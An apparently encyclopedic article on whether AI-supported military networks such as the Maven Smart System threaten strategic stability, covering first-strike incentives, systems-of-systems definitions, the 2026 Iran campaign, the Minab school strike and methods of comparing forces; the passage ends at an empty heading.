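# AI-supported systems of systems and strategic stability: force balances, older weapons and warning time

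## Strategic stability and the argument that AI endangers it

Strategic stability exists when no rival has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for an arms advantage. American strategists worked out the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its bombers on their airfields. Soviet leaders had similar fears.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of strategic stability. Armed forces are linking sensors, command centres and weapons into systems of systems, networks whose parts can each work alone but do more together. In these networks, AI sorts data, proposes targets and assigns weapons. Several analysts argue that this makes military balances harder to judge, gives new value to weapons thought obsolete, and leaves less time to recognise an attack, so that a government may escalate in haste or in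 error. Much of the concern is about conventional forces, but these analysts most fear a conventional crisis that turns nuclear.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes lasting stability as a condition in which states have no incentive to launch a first strike, crises are manageable, and arms races do not get out of control. Specialists usually divide this into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first during a crisis, and arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build up forces for fear of falling behind.

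Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, took their definitions of arms race stability and crisis stability from a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. According to the report, a new weapon harms arms race stability if the other side is likely to respond with a deployment of its own, which then provokes a still larger one from the first side. It harms crisis stability if it adds significant incentives to start a nuclear attack, particularly to attack before there is time to collect reliable information and weigh the options.

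Missiles with several warheads, which both superpowers fielded in the 1970s, show how new technology can weaken strategic stability even if neither side adds missiles. Suppose that two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, neither country can disarm the other, because that would take 200 missiles. If each carries ten, 20 missiles are enough, and the attacker still has 80 left. Each country would then gain a great deal by striking first, and each knows that the other would too.

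Altmann and Sauer use the same weapon, the multiple-warhead missile, to show how arms race stability and crisis stability affect each other. An arms race produced the missile, which made crises more dangerous. Crisis instability also affected the arms race, because fear of a surprise attack gave both superpowers a motive to put missiles on submarines. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton goes further and treats both kinds of instability as the result of a single fear, that an opponent might use nuclear weapons first. In a crisis that fear is felt over minutes or days, and in an arms race over years.

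Conventional forces can be unstable in the same way. The stated aim of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, was to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action on the continent. Limits on troops and tanks in a given area served that aim partly by slowing an attack, because assembling an army takes time and attracts attention.

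### Why secure retaliation removes the reason to strike first

The economist Thomas Schelling called the central problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" and illustrated it with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may worry that the other will shoot out of fear, and each can guess what the other is thinking, so either may fire even though neither wanted to.

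Fear of this kind can lead to an attack when a government expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Suppose it puts its loss at 0 if nobody attacks and at 100 if its rival strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it destroys most of the rival's missiles and suffers a loss of only 20 from the remainder, whether or not the rival was planning to attack. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival is about to attack. Striking first therefore looks better once the government puts that chance above 20 per cent. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

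Now suppose the government sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival wants war for reasons of its own, which is well under the threshold. But the rival might also attack out of fear. If the government puts the chance of this at 15 per cent in cases where the rival does not want war, the total chance of an attack is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 23.5 per cent. This is over the threshold, so the government attacks, although by its own estimate the rival, which can make the same calculation, would probably have done nothing.

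Retaliatory forces, meaning nuclear forces expected to survive a first strike and hit back, reduce the benefit of striking first. If the rival keeps enough missiles on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike would prevent little of the damage that the rival could inflict.

| | Rival's missiles exposed | Rival's missiles secure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from striking first | 20 | 95 |
| Loss from being struck first | 100 | 100 |
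| Chance of attack at which striking first looks cheaper | above 20% | above 95% |

A suspicion of 23.5 per cent is now far below the threshold. The government's own retaliatory forces also help, because if it is sure it can retaliate later, it can wait out an ambiguous warning, and a rival who knows this has less to gain from a surprise attack.

This calculation assumes that leaders reason calmly. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of journal essays on emerging technologies, think the assumption untenable because people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and make large, systematic errors. The calculation is still useful for sorting the worries about AI. Technology that exposes retaliatory forces lowers the threshold, and technology that hurries or misleads a government distorts its estimate of the chance of attack.

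### Wider uses of the term

Governments also use "strategic stability" more loosely. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START nuclear treaty talks, distinguished the narrow sense from two broader ones: the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and an international situation generally unfavourable to war. American officials mostly use the narrow sense, while Russian officials switch between all three, so two delegations can endorse strategic stability and mean different things by it. China has at times refused to apply the term to itself, arguing that stability presupposes a nuclear balance.

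Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses an intermediate definition, in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power and no one needs to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately. The discussion below uses the narrow, two-part definition and extends it to conventional forces. Wars can still occur when stability in this sense holds. A government may invade a neighbour because it wants territory, without any fear of surprise attack. Confidence that a conflict will stay below the nuclear level may even make smaller wars more tempting, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

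### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from several authors, the case that AI-supported networks endanger stability runs as follows.

1. AI-supported networks raise a force's fighting power in ways that outsiders cannot see.
2. Weapons that analysts had discounted as obsolete therefore count again, since a network can make up for some of what they lack.
3. Events move faster, so less time remains for warning and for attack assessment, the judgement of whether a detected attack is real, how large it is, who launched it and what it is aimed at.
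4. Leaders who are unsure of the balance and short of time are likelier to misread an opponent and react wrongly.
5. Therefore the risk of escalation rises.

Ignorance about the balance of forces and shortage of time are separate problems, and solving one might not solve the other. Leaders might still have too little time in a crisis even if intelligence services became good at measuring each other's networks, and commanders who agreed to slow everything down might still have no idea who would win.

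*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, observes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expects different parties to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. This seems hard to deny, but it is less clear that such disagreement is dangerous. A government that cannot tell how strong its opponent is may leave that opponent alone, or it may conclude that it is falling behind and should act while it can. The argument depends on the second reaction being common, and Horowitz objects that writers on AI and nuclear risk generally make "strong negative assumptions" about what uncertainty will do.

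The argument that AI leaves leaders less time also needs qualifying. AI can speed up the choice of targets on a battlefield, but it doesn't make ballistic missiles fly faster. A quicker war therefore shortens the time for nuclear decisions only through some further link, such as a fear of losing command posts or missiles before anyone can give an order. The claim that leaders decide worse when hurried is better supported. Trinkunas and Lin count compressed timelines as harmful to stability in themselves, because intense time pressure lowers the quality of decisions. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025) add that an opaque recommendation from an AI system can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

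### How the argument developed

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, made the early case in 2017, but about a narrower class of weapons: autonomous weapon systems, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They expected an arms race because the technology depends on software and commercial parts that many countries can obtain. They also quoted Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where things happen faster than people can react. Work then conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might force the United States to reconsider.

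Altmann and Sauer described a crisis in which two swarms of armed drones operate close together. The control software on each side has a split second to respond to signs of an attack. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or react to a sudden move or a simple malfunction, and the other swarm would respond before any human could step in. They argued that Cold War false alarms had ended harmlessly because people had time to check them, and that machine-speed combat would remove that time. They also thought that cheap swarms, which put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against, would make a planned first strike more attractive. They based this forecast on Cold War experience and the behaviour of trading algorithms. By their own account, autonomous weapons were not yet operational and nobody could test such encounters beforehand. They also wrote that the escalatory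 mechanism would not take effect against an opponent without comparable weapons.

Altmann and Sauer already raise the point about hidden fighting power in their discussion of arms control, where they treat it as a problem for inspectors. An autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, since the difference can be as small as a checkbox in the software. This is just as much a problem for anyone trying to estimate an opponent's strength.

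A year later the debate began to move beyond "killer robots". Schörnig (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, pointed to software already in service, such as that of the German navy's Sachsen-class frigate, which can follow more than 1,000 airborne targets at once at distances of up to 400 kilometres. Schörnig argued that computers and networks leave commanders with less time and more data, so commanders hand more tasks to computers to keep up, which speeds things up again. This "vicious cycle" does not require autonomous weapons. A SIPRI volume on AI and nuclear risk (2019) also discussed how conventional uses of AI could lead to nuclear escalation.

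In 2021 Schörnig and Alwardt argued that many of the dangers to stability come from automated and networked warfare in general, and that years of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons had drawn attention away from this. They added that networking multiplies the effect of the forces it connects, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how effective those forces are, and that a mere rumour of an advantage can be enough to set off a build-up. Even a treaty that required a human to fire every weapon would not restrict the command networks that gather the data, draw up the picture of the battle and suggest what to do.

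An article in IPS Journal, a magazine on international politics, applied similar reasoning to "systems of systems" during the war in Ukraine. It argues that when equally capable opponents both send real-time data straight to the best-placed weapon, split seconds become decisive, and that the consequences could be dramatic in early-warning systems for nuclear attack. Designers must choose between a highly automatic network, which reacts quickly but is hard to reconfigure, and one that lets operators intervene, which is slower and weaker. The article proposes that higher commands set the conditions for opening fire in advance. It does not discuss the comparison of forces or the return of older weapons.

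The premise about older weapons is best understood as an inference from hidden fighting power. If much of a force's strength lies in its software and data links, an analyst who dismisses its old aircraft or launchers one by one may underestimate the force. *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (Reinhold, 2026) describes a related practice, "software defined defense", in which armed forces improve off-the-shelf hardware through software updates. This makes the inference plausible, although what works for new commercial drones may not work for forty-year-old tanks.

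The concern about time, by contrast, is now common. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, writes that military AI can lead to "much reduced times for warning and reaction" and so increase the risk of escalation. Altmann cites Chernavskikh and Palayer for this claim, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### The opposing view

Other analysts doubt that AI has any fixed effect on stability and expect the result to depend on how states use it. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work, and that leaders who wish to control escalation have good reason not to let software make nuclear decisions. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner could give a leader more time to think, and Trinkunas and Lin, though pessimistic on the whole, allow that AI might help governments identify real signals in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's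 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the experts who warn of destabilising effects also see stabilising ones, such as better early warning. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, holds that offensive use of AI "does not, on its own, raise or lower the nuclear threshold". Horowitz expects much to depend on how confident nuclear-armed states already are in their ability to retaliate, and thinks AI has been used in nuclear forces too recently for the evidence to support either side.

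## What AI-supported systems of systems are

An air defence network is the standard example of a system of systems. Separate units run its radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres, and the links between them let a battery fire at an aircraft that only a distant radar can detect. If AI does part of the work, such as combining the radar data or choosing the battery, the network is an AI-supported system of systems.

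### Maier's criteria

The usual definition of a system of systems comes from the engineer Mark Maier, whose *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) set two conditions. The components must be able to work usefully if separated (operational independence), and their owners must keep running them at least partly for their own purposes (managerial independence).

Many writers credit Maier with five criteria, adding geographic distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, geographic distribution means that the components are so far apart that they can exchange information but not large amounts of mass or energy. The presentation says evolutionary development means that functions are added and removed over the years, and emergent behaviour means that the main purposes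 of the whole arise from functions that no single component has.

*Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* traces the list of five to a 1996 paper by Maier. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for engineers, calls the five "characteristics (not criteria)" and treats only the two kinds of independence as decisive. By 1998 Maier had rejected distance as a test. Independently run weapons and sensors on a single ship count as a system of systems, while a network with one buyer and one commander does not, even if it covers hundreds of square miles.

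A missile is a single system, not a system of systems, because its motor, body and sensor are useless apart. A warship's radar, guns and missiles can each function without the others, and together they may be as complicated as an air defence network on land. But the warship is still a single system by Maier's standard if one authority bought them as a unit and one captain commands them. It becomes a system of systems if it also carries, for example, a marine helicopter squadron with its own commander and its own tasks ashore.

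A swarm of identical drones that one unit buys and flies as a set is not a system of systems, because the drones lack managerial independence, even if each could fly alone. A swarm formed for one attack from one brigade's reconnaissance drones and another's armed drones is harder to classify. It qualifies because each brigade has other uses for its drones the rest of the day. SEBoK notes that a system of systems need not be permanent.

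An ordinary communications network, such as a battalion's radios, is usually only a component of a system of systems. The Internet is an exception, since its member networks work alone and have separate owners, and Maier counts it as a system of systems. The Internet delivers data, whereas a military system of systems such as an air defence network finds aircraft and shoots them down. Communications are still central to military systems of systems. Maier argued that when the components are independent, the interfaces between them are all that is left to design.

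Maier also distinguished systems of systems by who is in charge. Most air defence networks are "directed", meaning a central authority can give orders to the parts. In a "collaborative" network like the Internet, the parts cooperate more or less by choice. Maier warned that control weakens as a military network crosses the boundaries between army, navy and air force, and that designers who overestimate their control will count on cooperation that does not reliably occur. The problem is presumably worse in an alliance, or where a private company owns one of the parts.

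### Military origins

The military idea is older than Maier's definition. In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet planners worked on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which was to link sensors, computers and long-range conventional missiles to hit forces far behind the front. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that such weapons were bringing conventional forces closer in effect to weapons of mass destruction. Concern that conventional networks might upset the nuclear balance therefore predates modern AI by decades.

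Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, popularised the phrase "system-of-systems" in American military circles with a 1996 essay. He expected the United States to gain a large advantage by connecting its sensors, command networks and precision weapons, most of which it already owned or had on order. About twenty years later, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed "mosaic warfare". Its planners compared existing forces to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits in only one place. They wanted a force more like a mosaic, so that commanders could combine many cheap units in different ways and keep operating after losing some.

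Chinese military writers describe modern war as "systems confrontation", a contest between whole networks of forces. In their view, a side can win without destroying most of its opponent's weapons if it paralyses the opponent's network by attacking command centres, data links and sensors. This matters for stability because a force that depends on its network could lose that network in the first hours of a war.

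### A kill chain, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The best public evidence on how AI changes the kill chain is about the Maven Smart System, the main AI targeting platform of the US armed forces. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

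CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform in detail (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington). Suppose that the target is a missile launcher on a truck. The work divides roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible launchers in satellite and drone imagery | Confirm or reject the marks |
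| Fix | Shows imagery, radar data and intercepted signals on one map | Decide what the object is and whether they may attack it |
| Track | Compares detections over time and passes on the position | Redirect a drone or satellite if the truck moves |
| Assign | Ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose a weapon and approve the attack |
| Strike | Carries the order to the unit | Fire, or call off the attack |
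| Assess | Displays new imagery of the site | Judge the damage and decide whether to strike again |

Finding targets used to be difficult because analysts had more images than they could examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from its satellites. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. Analysts can now work much faster by starting from the objects that software has marked, but they may never look at a launcher that the software missed.

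Fixing a target used to require collecting data from many places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. At those proportions, software that cut the collection time to a tenth would shorten a 100-minute job to under 13 minutes. Even if software made collection instant, three minutes of analysis would remain, which could be shortened only by doing less analysis or having software do it.

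The clearest figure on tracking is for how fast threat intelligence reaches cockpits. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting this time from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which is at least 400 times faster. However, this measures how quickly aircrews learn of a danger to themselves, not how well anyone can follow a moving launcher.

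Staff used to assign weapons by moving detections by hand between eight or nine computer systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They can now do it in one. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the single system also suggests which weapon to use, taking into account how many are left and how well each has worked on similar targets, and automatically checks the legal case for attacking. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planning that took hours or days now takes minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that AI tools can turn hours or days into "seconds", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The two claims may refer to different tasks.

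AI saves little time in the strike itself. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, however its target was chosen. If planning once took six hours and now takes ten minutes, the time from decision to impact falls from 400 minutes to 50, of which 40 are flight. There is no comparable public figure for assessing the results of a strike. A drone may show within minutes that a launcher is on fire, but learning who was inside a building can take months.

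The best-known measure of the whole process is the number of staff it needs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, while the older cell had more than 2,000. Matching the older cell's performance with fewer staff does not mean that the corps worked faster.

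### Networks in use

Maven has spread quickly. CSIS reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users by May 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

Maven is also becoming the core of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the American effort to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, and of allies, from the front line to headquarters. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform in its 2027 budget. The larger effort is far from complete. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals for tracking progress. The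 auditors also found duplicated work and restrictive rules on sharing data. Maier predicted these difficulties for networks that cross service boundaries.

Private suppliers pose a similar problem because, in Maier's terms, a component's owner can have purposes of its own. Maven's language-model features have run on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude and refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A Pentagon official conceded that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and that switching models on classified networks took a lot of work.

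NATO bought a version of the American Maven system in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. US Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

Volunteers began developing Ukraine's Delta system years before the Russian invasion of 2022, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. Delta gathers reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a map that opens in a web browser. Later additions stream drone video and use AI to mark vehicles in it. The government allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Units at the front often connect through Starlink, a satellite service owned by SpaceX, another private company with a say in how the network operates.

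Much less is public about Chinese systems. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use big data and AI to find weak points in the American network and then direct strikes at them, but this does not show what Chinese units have in service. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese military articles on AI and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Outsiders know little about how well China's networks function.

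### The 2026 operations against Iran

The largest known use of such a network began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data on enemy positions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude was a reasoning layer within it, and Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril, integrated sensor data. Reports differ on Claude's role. The Washington Post described the combined system as suggesting hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. The New York Times (2026) reported that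 Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Admiral Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

It is hard to tell from the number of strikes how much AI added. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the opening attack as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons cannot be measuring the same thing. If the United States managed about half this scale in 2003 without Maven, much of AI's contribution may lie in the staff work that precedes a strike.

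Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a similar claim, reported by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. He said that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would cut labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300, far more than the hundredfold saving in the army's exercises, but Sankar's company sells the product. Rudaw also relays a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it had language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. US forces never sustained a strike rate close to that, evidently because aircraft, munitions and human approval limited them.

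The White House's breakdown of the 13,000 targets includes 1,450 connected with Iran's industrial base. Factories don't move, and planners can choose them long before a war. Because the total includes many fixed sites, it is weak evidence of how quickly the network could find and strike a moving launcher, the task that matters most for the survival of an opponent's missiles. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that militaries have been bringing AI into targeting for nearly a decade, but that the scale and pace of the Iran campaign appeared new.

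### How such networks fail

Most of the links in a military network are radio signals, which an opponent can jam or imitate. Satellite navigation is especially exposed because so many weapons rely on it. Disrupting it can make weapons miss even if the software chose their targets perfectly. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told the US Congress in 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6 per cent some weeks later, once Russian forces had adapted.

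A true system of systems has some protection against this because its parts can work alone. Maier noted that designers of air defence networks plan for many levels of fallback, down to a gunner with binoculars. This protection requires every component to have some equipment that duplicates what others have, so Maier concluded that a system of systems always costs more than a single system designed for the same purpose. An armed force loses the protection if it strips out the duplicates to save money or stops training people to work without the network.

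Bad weather and camouflage also weaken a network at its first step. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy rate.

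One weak step can greatly reduce how often the whole kill chain works. If its six steps succeed independently, each nine times in ten, the chain works 53 per cent of the time. If the success rate for finding targets falls to 60 per cent while the others stay the same, the chain works 35 per cent of the time, and if it falls to 30 per cent, the chain works 18 per cent of the time. Making the other five steps faster does not change these figures, although it may allow more attempts.

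The most serious known failure of the Iran campaign involved old data and unconnected software. On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, the vast majority of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. US records listed the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The database's replacement was years behind schedule.

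Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed. The inquiry was still unpublished in October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Whatever the software did, an old mistake at the second step of the kill chain passed through all the later steps. In a fast network, people have fewer days to notice such a mistake.

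Some targeting experts want to prevent a repetition by connecting the databases and adding automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps. This might well have worked at Minab, but connecting everything brings a different danger, which the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow thought serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, however rare they may be. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add further interactions.

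On 15 January 1990, a switch in AT&T's American long-distance telephone network reset itself after a minor fault. When it returned to service, its messages triggered a software bug in neighbouring switches, which reset and triggered the bug in others. The fault spread because the switches ran the same software, and it badly disrupted the network for about nine hours. A military network in which every headquarters uses the same platform and target database could spread an error in a similar way. Several screens showing the same target would look like confirmation, even if they all drew on one wrong entry.

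SEBoK notes that a system of systems may behave unpredictably even when engineers understand every component, and that owners update their components at different times. Testing cannot rule out such behavior. End-to-end tests are often too expensive or impossible, so the only good measure of performance may come from real operations. The operators of a network built for war between major powers would therefore discover some of its faults during the war.

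### Lindsay's objection

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that military AI will work as well as its supporters and critics expect. *Prediction and Judgment*, his 2022 article with the economist Avi Goldfarb, argues that AI is an inexpensive way to make predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information from data. Decisions also require suitable data and a judgement about what is worth doing. Online retailers have both, because their customers behave much as they did last month and the goal is to sell more. Both are harder to get in war, where opponents hide, deceive and change their methods, and commanders may disagree about the aim.

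Lindsay and Goldfarb therefore expected AI to do best in orderly, repetitive work such as logistics, and worst in command and strategy. They also thought that relying on AI would make data and human judgement more important, and so more attractive targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) likewise says that AI does not reduce the need for human judgement. If this is right, the networks may be slower and less dependable in a major war than the theory of instability assumes.

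These networks have nonetheless worked in real wars. Maven supported thousands of strikes in Iran over more than five weeks, and Delta has kept running through years of Russian jamming and missile attacks. These wars have evidently not disrupted data and institutions enough to make AI useless. Delta faced the harder test, because in Iran the United States chose when to begin and had years to build its target files. Those conditions are close to the orderly setting in which Lindsay expects AI to do well.

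But Minab fits Lindsay's argument closely, because the failure lay in the institution that kept the data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence on harm suggests otherwise. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

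The wider course of the war also supports the point about judgement. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that went through the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

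## Why networked forces are harder to compare

Feldstein thought American leaders misjudged what Maven could achieve, even though they had full access to it. A rival government has far less information for judging how much such a network adds to American strength. It needs to estimate the force balance, the relative ability of two sides to prevail in combat, which can differ greatly from the number of weapons each side owns. Analysts have worked on this problem since early in the Cold War, but all of their methods have trouble accounting for software and data links.

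### Counts and treaty ceilings

The simplest way to compare forces is to sort weapons into categories and count them. In *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) notes that counting is quick and requires few subjective judgements, but ignores quality. An American M1A1 and a Soviet-designed T-72 each count as one tank, although the M1A1's thermal sights, better targeting and thicker armour were decisive in the 1991 Gulf War.

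The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited weapons by simple counts. It allowed each of the two alliances 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A tank built in 1955 used as much of the allowance as one built in 1990. The rule for aircraft was even cruder, since an A-10 that attacks tanks, an F-15 that fights other aircraft and an F-111 bomber each counted as one. Negotiators left out warships, partly because ships move so easily that inspectors would have struggled to track them.

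The treaty's crude rules suited its purpose of preventing large-scale attacks. SIPRI (2015) describes its inspections as highly intrusive, and tanks in a depot are easy to count. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at a howitzer whether its crew will receive a target from a drone in ten seconds or ten minutes. An army could have stayed within all five of the treaty's ceilings while new software doubled the effect of its artillery.

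Russia stopped participating in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2015 and formally withdrew in 2023, after which NATO members suspended the treaty. Both sides have therefore lost even the counts that its inspections used to provide.

### Scores for quality

Analysts give each weapon a score to account for quality. The best-known system is WEI/WUV, short for weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) traces it to the US Army's analysis agency in the early 1970s. Analysts rate each weapon against others of its type, weight each type by its importance in ground combat, and add up the results for a division. They then divide by the total for a US armoured division, so a unit with half that total counts as 0.5 armoured division equivalents.

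For a time, the two Cold War alliances seem to have measured military strength in much the same way. The CIA (1977) compared American scores with those in a Soviet document that rated both sides' weapons and divisions, and found that the two methods gave nearly identical ratios of Warsaw Pact to NATO strength in Central Europe. Similar results were probably easier to get because both sides were rating tanks and guns, whose range, calibre and armour an intelligence service can discover.

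Agreement on the scores did not settle who would win. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, calculated the ratio of Warsaw Pact to NATO ground forces under three sets of assumptions:

| | Favourable to NATO | Middle range | Less favourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's delay in mobilising | None | 4 days | 7 days |
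| France mobilises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia mobilise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to ready the least prepared Soviet divisions | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | 25 days |
| Ratio of Pact to NATO strength | Never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day 2, never below 1.7 |

Most experts put the highest ratio that NATO could withstand across the whole front between 1.2 and 2.0. The ratios in the table therefore imply outcomes ranging from a secure defence to a likely defeat, although both sides have the same kinds of weapons in every column. Lussier concluded that neither alliance could be confident of victory.

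WEI/WUV scores also omitted aircraft, support equipment, training, morale and leadership. Lippert says they omitted command and control too. Much of what a network contributes belongs to these categories, so a data link that doubled an artillery battery's hits would not have changed the battery's score.

The scores that did exist changed slowly. Lussier estimated that equipping American forces with the most modern tanks, helicopters and rocket launchers would cost up to $48 billion over twenty years and shift the overall ratio by only 2 per cent. An opponent would have had years to notice. A software update can reach a whole force much faster, and satellites can't photograph it.

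Lippert proposes a newer scoring system that gives an infantry soldier one point as a baseline and includes "force multipliers" such as command, communications and intelligence. This brings networks into the calculation. Lippert notes that modern targeting systems can significantly improve a gun designed half a century ago, but acknowledges that the scoring is highly subjective. The multiplier may affect the result more than any other number, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

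### Net assessment

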